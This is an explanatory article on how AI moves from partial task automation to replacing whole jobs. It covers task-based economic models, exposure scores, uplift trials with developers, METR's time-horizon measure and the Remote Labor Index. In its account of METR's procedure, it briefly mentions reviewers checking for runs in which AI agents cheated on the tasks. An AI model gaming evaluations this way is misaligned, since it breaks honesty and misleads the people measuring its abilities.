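# From Partial Task Automation to the Replacement of Whole Human Roles: Models, Past Cases and Warning Signs

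## Tasks, roles and what counts as replacement

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually automates parts of a job first. A program drafts the letter, reads the scan or writes the first version of the code, and a person does the rest. This arrangement can last for decades, and it can make the person more productive and better paid. It can also end, sometimes within a few years, with nobody employed in the job. Economists studied the shift from partial automation to replacement long before AI, in the histories of workers such as weavers and bank tellers. Researchers who study the risks of AI need to know how far a system that greatly helps an expert is from one that does the expert's work alone. Both groups want to know what determines when a job stops needing a person, whether that can happen abruptly while AI improves steadily, and which measurements would give warning.

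Much of the disagreement comes from loose terminology. In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, Autor (2013) complained that inconsistent definitions of "task" confuse economists, and defined a task as a piece of work that yields some output. Skills are the abilities a worker draws on to carry out tasks. For example, being good with figures is a skill that helps a worker with the task of checking an invoice against a delivery note. Because a task has its own output, an organisation can in principle hand it to someone else or to a machine.

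A role is the set of tasks and responsibilities that an organisation employs one person to carry out. Labour statisticians use "job" in nearly the same sense. The classification adopted by experts at the ILO, the United Nations labour agency, defines a job as a set of tasks and duties meant for one person, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks are very similar (ILO, 2007). For example, a hospital's post for a night-shift radiologist is a role, and radiology is an occupation.

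Partial automation means that machines do some tasks of a role while a person does, directs or checks the rest. Replacement means that the work of the role continues without anyone doing, directing or checking it, whatever happens to the people who held the role. A company that has software route its calls and retrains all its switchboard operators as salespeople has replaced the operator role, even though nobody lost a job. A law firm that lays off half its lawyers in a slow year has not replaced the role, because the remaining lawyers still do the work.

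### Capability, cost advantage and replacement

"AI will replace radiologists" can mean that AI will become able to do all of a radiologist's work (capability), that it will become able to do that work for less than a radiologist costs (cost advantage), or that organisations will stop employing radiologists. Only the last is replacement in the strict sense.

Even specialists blur the first steps between automating tasks and replacing workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, counted an occupation as fully automatable once unaided machines could do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition combines capability with cost advantage, while the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" set replacement aside. In 2023 the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task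 by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. Because occupations consist of tasks, the gap of about 70 years is hard to defend as a forecast, but it suggests that people think of an occupation as more than a list of tasks.

Machines can often do a task, but not more cheaply than people. In Autor's example, Nissan used many robots to assemble cars in Japan and far fewer in India. The company had the same technology available in both countries, but Indian wages were about a tenth of Japanese wages.

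Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, measured the gap for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They asked workers and other experts how accurate the work had to be in 420 visual tasks across 263 occupations, then estimated the cost of training a model to each level of accuracy. Going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy, so a firm building its own system often does best to stop at good accuracy and leave the uncertain cases to people. For single firms, automation was cost-effective for only about 11% of the wages attached to the exposed tasks, and most of that saving came from partial automation.

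Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run too, but their other results weaken that conclusion. When all firms with the same task share the development cost of one AI service, far more tasks become worth automating, and firms that adopt the service typically automate most of the task. Large general-purpose models are sold this way, so the 11% is best read as a figure for bespoke systems.

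Even when AI is cheaper to run, an employer may keep a person in the job because mistakes also cost money. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) compare the costs of people and AI after adding a charge for risk. The risks include errors, absence and turnover for people, and unreliability, rule breaches and reputational damage for AI. Suppose a person processes an insurance claim for $20, while an AI system does it for $12 but causes an average of $10 in losses per claim. The person keeps the task because the AI's total cost is $22. If better software cuts the expected losses to $7, the AI's total falls to $19, and a cost-minimising firm hands over every claim after only a small improvement in the system. The model is theoretical and leaves out the cost of switching, which in practice delays the handover. Banerjee and colleagues also stress that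 exposure to AI, adoption of AI, reassignment of tasks and change in employment are separate stages, and that evidence about one stage does not establish the next.

### Three awkward cases

Some translators who once wrote translations now correct a machine's. This is partial automation, because a person still does part of the work, but the central task of the role has changed from writing to correcting. If one corrector gets through as much text as four translators did, three posts can disappear while the role survives, so headcount and replacement need to be measured separately.

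A professional whom a firm keeps only to sign is harder to classify. If the engineer or accountant reads the AI's work and sometimes sends it back, the role is partly automated. If the signature is a formality that the law or a client requires, AI already does all the productive work, probably more cheaply, but it has not replaced the professional. The role then depends on the requirement, and a change in the requirement could end it overnight without any change in the technology, so nobody could predict its end by testing the technology.

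In the last case, AI takes over some of a role's tasks and the employer gives the rest to other staff. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, describes how this could happen to a radiologist who classifies images and advises other physicians. Once AI reads the images, the hospital has to decide how to regroup the remaining work. It might combine the advice with supervision of the AI in one broad role, or give the advice to a senior clinician and the supervision to a technical specialist. If the hospital splits the work and closes the old post, it has replaced the role even though AI cannot do all of the work.

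| Case | Can AI do all the work? | Does AI do the whole role more cheaply? | Has the employer emptied the role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator who corrects machine output | No | No, it still needs the corrector | No |
| Professional who only signs | Yes, except for the formal signature | Probably | No |
| Role whose remaining tasks go to other staff | No | No, people still do part of the work | Yes |

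So a role can disappear long after AI becomes able to do all of its tasks, or before then. An indicator that tracks only what AI can do alone will miss roles that employers eliminate by reassigning the remaining tasks.

### The task-based model

The standard economic account of automation starts from tasks and asks who does each one most cheaply. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, built the version from which much later work descends. They divided work into routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit rules, and nonroutine tasks, for which nobody could write the rules down. Their production function is

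Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

where Q is output, R is human labour in routine tasks, C is computer capital, N is human labour in nonroutine tasks, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the nonroutine part. The plus sign carries the main idea. Within routine tasks a unit of computing does exactly what a unit of labour does, so no employer will pay a person more for routine work than the computer costs. As computers get cheaper, routine pay falls with their price, firms use more routine input, and all of the increase comes from machines. Meanwhile the abundance of routine input makes nonroutine labour more valuable, and workers move towards it.

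American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this fairly well. Industries that relied heavily on routine tasks in 1960 adopted computers faster, and from the 1970s people did less routine work and more analysis, negotiation and management. The model accounted for about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same title.

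The reasoning of Autor and colleagues has held up better than their list of tasks. They gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of nonroutine work, and machines now do both. Later versions of the model no longer fix which tasks belong to people and which to machines. In the version Autor developed with Daron Acemoglu, any task can go to low-, medium- or high-skilled workers or to capital, and it goes to whichever has the lowest cost per unit. If a worker costs $30 an hour and completes five units in that time, each unit costs $6. A machine that costs $20 an hour and completes four units does each for $5, so it gets the task. If the wage falls to $20, the worker's unit cost drops to $4 and the task goes back to the worker.

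Automation displaces labour from existing tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) added an opposing force, reinstatement, in which innovation creates new tasks where people have the advantage. The paper attributes the slower growth of American employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Reinstatement affects whether people find work somewhere, but it protects a particular role only if the new tasks become part of that role.

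### Exposure scores

To apply the model to AI, researchers need to know which tasks AI could take. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues gave the best-known answer in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), written when GPT-4 was new. They used O*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations through about 19,000 tasks, and had both human raters and GPT-4 judge the tasks. A task counted as exposed if access to a large language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs with no loss of quality. The raters separated tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up this much from tasks that would need additional software.

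The score for an occupation is a weighted average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double. For example, an occupation might have four core tasks, each with a weight of 0.2, and two supplemental tasks, each with a weight of 0.1. If a chatbot alone could halve the time for two core tasks and one supplemental task, the occupation's exposure would be 50%. If a chatbot with extra software could also halve the time for a third core task, counting that task in full would raise exposure to 70%. Counting it at half weight, as Eloundou and colleagues did for their main figures, would give 60%.

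Their main estimate was that about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Interpreters and translators were among the most exposed, at 82% on the main measure. The figures depend heavily on how one counts software that did not yet exist. By the human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the chatbot alone, but up to 49% had at least half exposed when that software was counted in full. The raters knew language models well but mostly did not work in the occupations they judged.

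None of these numbers is a forecast of lost jobs. Eloundou and colleagues described exposure as a proxy for economic impact, "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", and made no prediction about adoption. Readers have often ignored this warning. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by Alex Imas and a co-author, describes how Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put a dashboard of exposure scores online as a weekend project. A language model had quickly rated how digital each job was, but people shared the scores on social media as a list of jobs about to disappear.

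Autor has gone further and called exposure "not a very useful term". Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025) reports his comparison of two exposed occupations. Technology took over the expert part of taxi driving, which was knowing the routes and where to find passengers. More people could do the work, and between 2000 and 2020 employment rose by 249% while wages stagnated. Technology took over the simpler part of proofreading, and employment fell while wages rose. A single exposure score cannot distinguish these cases because it does not show which tasks were automated.

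Some newer measures of exposure are stricter. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) instructs its raters to count a task as exposed only if current technology could do a meaningful share of its core well and cheaply enough for typical employers to cut the human labour in it. Technology that only assists the worker does not qualify. This brings exposure closer to cost advantage, but it is still a judgement about single tasks.

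### From 60% exposure to the number employed

Suppose a consultancy sells reports, and each report takes ten tasks of one hour each. AI takes over six of the tasks, one a year. Labour per report falls from ten hours to nine, then eight, and reaches four after six years, a fall of 60%. Each task switches abruptly when the machine becomes cheaper, but ten small tasks with different switching dates add up to a steady slope. In general,

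labour per unit of output = original labour × (1 − the sum of the weights of the automated tasks).

Exposure of 60% means 60% less labour only if the weights match the time each task takes, AI does the exposed tasks completely, and the other tasks take as long as before. If AI only halves the time spent on the exposed tasks, the minimum for Eloundou and colleagues' threshold, labour per report falls by 30%.

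How many consultants keep their posts then depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Demand is elastic if this figure is above 1, which means customers spend more in total after a price cut, and inelastic if it is below 1, which means they spend less. Suppose the consultancy starts with 100 workers and 10,000 reports a year, labour is its only cost, the AI is free and customers get the whole saving. Each worker now produces 250 reports a year instead of 100, so the price falls by 60%.

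| Elasticity of demand | Reports sold after automation | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 40 |
| 0.5 | about 15,800 | 63 |
| 1 | 25,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | about 39,500 | 158 |

The same exposure can therefore remove 60 posts from the occupation or add 58. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans asks under what conditions that would hold. One requirement for everyone to keep a job is that customers buy ten times as much, because each unit would need only a tenth of the labour.

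Elastic demand cannot preserve a role once AI does all of its tasks. If we change one assumption, so that AI costs a tenth of what a person costs for the same task, and keep the elasticity at 1.5, employment climbs from 100 to about 135 by the time AI does 80% of the work. It then falls to about 121 at 90%, 91 at 95% and 28 at 99%, and at 100% it is zero however much customers buy. Real elasticities do not stay constant over such large price changes, so the exact figures mean little. But even in this simple additive model, growing employment is no evidence that a role is safe from replacement.

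### How well one input makes up for another

The elasticity of substitution concerns production rather than customers, and measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) contrasts self-checkout machines, which substitute for cashiers, with autopilots, which work alongside pilots. When machines substitute easily for people, a small improvement in the machines can shift a lot of work away from people, but when the two complement each other, better machines make people more valuable.

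Suppose a research report needs equal amounts of data analysis, which AI can do, and interviews, which only people can do. AI then makes analysis a hundred times more plentiful, while the number of interviews stays the same. If analysis could fully replace interviews, output would rise about fiftyfold. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, it rises tenfold, and with an elasticity of 0.5, it does not quite double. With an elasticity of zero, it does not rise at all, because each report still needs the same amount of interviewing. These figures come from the standard constant-elasticity formula with equal weights, which Autor also uses to combine tasks into a final product.

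Autor, Levy and Murnane use two elasticities of substitution in their model. The elasticity between a computer and a worker on the same routine task is infinite. The elasticity between routine and nonroutine tasks is 1, so cheap computing raises output but never makes the nonroutine work unnecessary. They chose 1 for convenience. A lower value would make nonroutine tasks a tighter limit on output, and a higher one would let firms get by with fewer of them.

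### The assumption of separable tasks

Even with an elasticity of 1, the original task model lets one kind of work affect the value of another. The exposure score removes that link. Adding up tasks one by one assumes that they are separable, meaning that automating one task doesn't change the time, quality or cost of any other. Imas and the co-author think this is almost certainly wrong for most real jobs, since a cook who gets only most of a recipe right still spoils the dinner. Time can also move between tasks. In one of Gans's examples, a lawyer uses the hours AI saves on document review to develop a better strategy.

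Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that some tasks have to come before others, and that most of their analysis fails if a list of tasks misrepresents how people actually do the work. Some later models drop separability by multiplying the qualities of the tasks, so one badly done task lowers the quality of the whole output. In others, the cost of automating a step depends on whether a person or a machine did the step before it.

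## Uplift: how much more a person achieves with AI

Uplift is what a person achieves with AI divided by what the same person achieves without it. The consultants in the example above each produced 100 reports a year before automation and 250 afterwards, so their uplift was 2.5. An uplift of 1 means AI made no difference, and an uplift below 1 means the person achieved less with it. Nobody can do the same piece of work for the first time twice, so researchers usually compare different people or different tasks. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, describe "human uplift studies", most of which compare the performance of a randomly chosen group with AI to that of a group without it. They call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no uplift.

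### One task, one worker, one project

Uplift on a task is usually larger than uplift on a worker's whole output, which is usually larger than the gain in a project's pace. For example, if a programmer spends half of each week writing code and the other half discussing designs and reviewing colleagues' work, and AI makes the programmer four times as fast at writing code, uplift on that task is 4. A five-day week's work now takes a little over three days, an uplift of 1.6 on the whole job. If a new feature used to need ten days of the programmer's work and ten days of waiting for tests and approvals, it now takes about 16 days instead of 20, so the project moves only 1.23 times as fast.

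Real figures can differ just as widely. Code output per contributor at Anthropic rose eightfold. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that a researcher's total output rose by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 and that the pace of research less than doubled.

Faster workers can also create delays for their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that the vendor Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 the individual gains had lasted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than the gains. In the example above, four extra days waiting for review would cancel the project's whole gain.

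### Uplift and the share of work automated

Let f be the share of a person's working time that AI removes, after subtracting the time the person spends instructing the AI, waiting for it and correcting it. Work that used to take T hours now takes (1 − f)T hours. If the person fills the free hours with more of the same work, then

uplift = T / ((1 − f)T) = 1 / (1 − f).

| Share of working time removed | Time needed for a former eight-hour day's work | Uplift |
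|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 hours | 1.33 |
| 50% | 4 hours | 2 |
| 80% | 1 hour 36 minutes | 5 |
| 90% | 48 minutes | 10 |
| 99% | about 5 minutes | 100 |

As AI takes over more of the work, uplift rises slowly at first and very steeply at the end. Automating the first four hours of an eight-hour day doubles output. Going from 90% to 99% automated saves only another 43 minutes but multiplies output by ten. If AI took over a further 10% of the original hours every year, uplift would reach 2 after five years and 10 after nine. After ten years no human time would be left, and the formula would no longer give a value because it would divide by zero.

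The formula also shows why large gains on single tasks often raise total output only a little. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of a, it saves s × (1 − 1/a) of the total time. Kwa points out that a researcher who used to spend half their time coding can at most double their total output, however fast coding becomes, if the other half of the work is a strict bottleneck.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* found that people regularly used the company's model, Claude, for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that Claude cut the time for these tasks by 80%. With these figures, the formula gives an overall gain of about 10%. Anthropic's estimate was about 17%, because its method assumes that people respond by doing more of the tasks that now take less time.

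METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thinks even 17% is probably too high. Anthropic estimated the time saved on requests people brought to Claude, such as translating one paragraph, and then applied those estimates to broad entries in the O*NET database, such as translating written materials. People bring a chatbot the work it is good at, so AI may save much less time on the rest of the work in each entry.

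### What the person still adds

Uplift compares a person who has AI with the same person who doesn't. An employer who is thinking of closing the post needs a different comparison, between the person with AI and the AI alone. The remaining human contribution is

output of the person and AI together / output of the AI alone.

At 1 or below, the person adds nothing.

Uplift can stay the same while the AI's output without a person rises from nothing to almost the level they reach together. Suppose an analyst working alone makes one report a day. AI can draft four a day, but it always skips a check against the client's accounts that every report needs. The firm gets four acceptable reports a day if the analyst does the checks, and none otherwise. Later versions of the AI do the check themselves and get it right more and more often, until 39 drafts in 40 are acceptable without the analyst's help.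 The AI alone then makes 3.9 acceptable reports a day, but the firm still gets only four with the analyst, because the AI still drafts four.

| Acceptable reports a day from AI alone | Uplift | Remaining human contribution | Output lost if the analyst leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | no finite value | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 3.9 | 4 | 1.03 | 2.5% |

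A researcher who measured only uplift would get 4 every time and conclude that nothing had changed, even though the analyst's contribution had fallen from the firm's entire output to a tenth of a report a day.

The employer may not wait that long. If a report is worth $300 and the analyst costs $400 a day, the job stops paying for itself once the AI alone makes about 2.7 reports a day, when the remaining human contribution is still 1.5. A firm that could spend the saved wages on running more AI would cut the job even earlier.

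Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, uses farming to show how much the two comparisons can differ. Without machines, farm output would probably fall by well over 90%, so the uplift from machinery is more than tenfold. Without people, output would fall by 100%, because tractors don't farm by themselves. Farming still needs people after centuries of growing uplift.

Cotra names three points on the way there. AI reaches adequacy when it can produce anything at all in a field without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as in chess. In the analyst's case, AI would reach adequacy with the first acceptable report it produced alone. It would reach parity when it could produce more than one report a day alone, since the analyst can produce one a day without it, and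 supremacy when it could produce more than the four a day that they produce together.

The point at which AI becomes adequate is easy to miss, Cotra notes, because nobody gives real work to a system that can only just do it. Finding out what people still contribute therefore takes a deliberate test in which they don't help the AI. The research group Epoch AI ran such a test on its own work in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of employees, so people there still contribute something.

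### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known measurement of uplift dates from the first half of 2025, and the tools it tested are long out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. Defining the tasks in advance mattered because AI can increase the number of lines written or changes submitted without getting more work done.

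Across 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, the developers needed 19% more time when they could use AI, an uplift of about 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, so their misjudgement was mostly about the effect of AI.

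Screen recordings suggested some reasons for the poor result. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI could add little. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to beginners, new projects or later models.

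The same paper contains an early example of uplift differing from unaided ability. AI slowed the experts down even though it could already do a good part of their tasks alone. In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, AI agents working without human help could often write the core of a fix correctly, although they left out documentation and tests.

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why the experiment had failed to give a reliable answer. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the uncertainty was large, ranging from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

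METR thought these estimates were probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although the study paid $50 an hour for work of their own choosing. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

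Withholding a few tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI would save 26% of the time overall, but if the developer withholds the two tasks on which it helps most, the measured saving is only 10%. The 2025 trial probably had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial.

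### Speed and value

In early 2026 METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and it published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked three questions about how much more valuable AI had made their work, such as how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR asked one of these questions about several dates, and respondents said their work was 1.3 times as valuable with AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

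There are good reasons to discount these answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

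The gap between speed and value is more informative than either figure, and METR had explained where such a gap comes from. Suppose a programmer writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. The programmer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so they now produce four documents and eight changes. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5.

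If people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the figures for old and new tasks. The figure for old tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that AI has made faster. The figure for new tasks is too high because it counts as saved the full time that work would have taken by hand, even when nobody would have done it by hand. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, the three measures are as follows.

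| Speed-up on code changes | Uplift on old tasks | Gain in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (from 1 hour to 30 minutes) | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 times (from 5 hours to 1 hour) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |

Measures of uplift differ more as AI gets better at some tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. In an example from METR's survey report, an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, so the academic can truthfully report an uplift of 3.9 even if hardly anyone needed the website.

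The link between uplift and automation derived above doesn't hold here. The academic still does all the old work by hand, which takes nine-tenths of the week, so AI has removed none of it. Yet the formula, applied in reverse, would convert an uplift of 3.9 into a 74% cut in working time. Only uplift on old tasks can be converted into a share of the job automated, and surveys that ask people how much faster they work probably don't measure that uplift.

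### Why the experiment fails as AI improves

A trial of uplift needs people who work without AI, and better AI makes them harder to find and more expensive. At an uplift of 10, a task that takes eight hours with AI takes 80 without it. At the 2025 trial's rate of pay, that one task would cost $12,000. The people who agree to work without AI will increasingly be those who gain least from it. If they have not worked that way for years, they may also be slower than they once were, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

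The 16 specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described similar trouble in fields from biosecurity to education. Ordinary software now includes AI tools, so it is unclear what "without AI" should mean, and participants in the comparison group may use them anyway. Companies also update their models mid-study. The specialists suggest remedies including frozen versions of models, shared libraries of tasks and agreed rules for comparison groups. These would make results easier to compare, but would not make people more willing to work without AI.

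*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot of METR's latest study design, in which everyone used AI and had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the task was fixed, nobody could hold back the hard parts or switch to Cadillac tasks. However, the result measures only the gain from one model to the next, not how much either improves on working without AI.

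Uplift remains the right measure when a person will stay in the role regardless of what AI can do. A hospital that must keep a doctor on every case needs to know how many cases a doctor can handle with AI. Uplift also suits concerns about what AI could help people do, such as a novice attempting dangerous laboratory work. Measuring it can show that a popular tool wastes its users' time without their noticing, as happened in 2025. A fixed task is more useful for judging how close a role is to replacement if the AI also attempts it alone, because comparing that result with the result of a person using AI shows how much the person still contributes.

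## End-to-end completion: work AI finishes without a person

End-to-end completion means AI takes a piece of work from assignment to acceptable result without human help. A person may still write the assignment and judge the result. If an editor gives an AI a topic and prints the article it returns, the AI has completed the article end to end. If the editor instead reads a draft and tells the AI to find a better source, the two have written the article together, and it belongs in a study of uplift.

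Completion rates depend on how someone specifies the job and judges the result, which a headline figure doesn't show. Writing a careful specification can be a large part of the work. When a shop owner asks for a better website, the AI has to find out what is wrong with the old one, but a tester who lists every page and function has already done that work. Judging the result can also be hard to automate. A program can check whether code gives the right output, but it is much worse at telling whether a colleague could maintain the code.

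Testers also decide how many attempts the AI gets. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 87.5%. The extra attempts help only if somebody can pick out the good result.

The success rate an employer needs depends on the cost of failure. Suppose a good result is worth V and a bad one causes a loss of L. Leaving aside the AI's running costs, handing over the job pays when the probability of success, p, satisfies

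p × V > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (V + L).

If a good result is worth $100 and a bad one costs $100, the AI has to succeed more than 50% of the time to be worth using. If a bad result costs $900, the threshold is 90%, and at $9,900 it is 99%. The same AI can therefore be worth using for advertising slogans but not for payroll, where mistakes cost more.

The designers of four widely cited measures made these choices differently.

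| Measure | What the AI receives | Who judges | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | A self-contained technical task | Mostly a program | The result passes the task's tests |
| Remote Labor Index | The brief and files from a real freelance project | People | A reasonable client would accept the work |
| OpenAI's GDPval | A professional assignment with reference files | Professionals in the same occupation | The work is at least as good as a professional's |
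| MIT's worker ratings | A text-based task with all the necessary information | Workers with experience of the job | A manager would accept the work without edits |

### METR's time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with other researchers at METR, proposed rating an AI by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to complete it.

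METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR first pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need two, four and eight hours, it counts as a four-hour task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve of the form

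log-odds of success = a − b × log10(task length),

where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The 50% horizon is the length at which the log-odds are 0, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are about 1.39.

In February 2026, METR first estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80% success. These figures make b about 1.2, so the model would have a 23% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

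A 14-hour horizon means that the AI can replace 14 hours of human labour with a 50% success rate. As METR (2026) stressed in January, it does not measure how long the AI works, and the AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The 50% is an average, and the chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on those mixed tasks was 50% per attempt, three attempts would raise the overall success rate from 50% to 62.5%, compared with 87.5% in the example above.

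In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

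To locate the 50% point on the curve, METR needs tasks that the AI fails as well as tasks it completes, but by early 2026 its collection had few tasks that the best models could not do. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had revised its estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

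Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. If three people each spent 160 hours on a one-month task, at the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its 2025 trial, it would cost $72,000, and some of them might fail. Test designers therefore often guess how long a person would need, and Cotra notes that they do so more often for long tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates the effect of such uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the pace of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves.

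Even with exact human times, a doubling of the time horizon would not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

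METR published a new version of the measurement on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, which needs human judges. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

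One likely reason for the gap is the way companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. AI therefore improves fastest on the tasks that are easiest to score automatically, and a collection of only such tasks will overstate progress on the rest of a job. METR has begun to correct for this, but has had to give up some of the measured human times and automatic scoring that made the original horizon precise.

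### Freelance projects and professional assignments

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects by freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, including architectural designs, animations, audio production and web applications. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, and the average project was worth about $600. The AI receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

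| Date | AI | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
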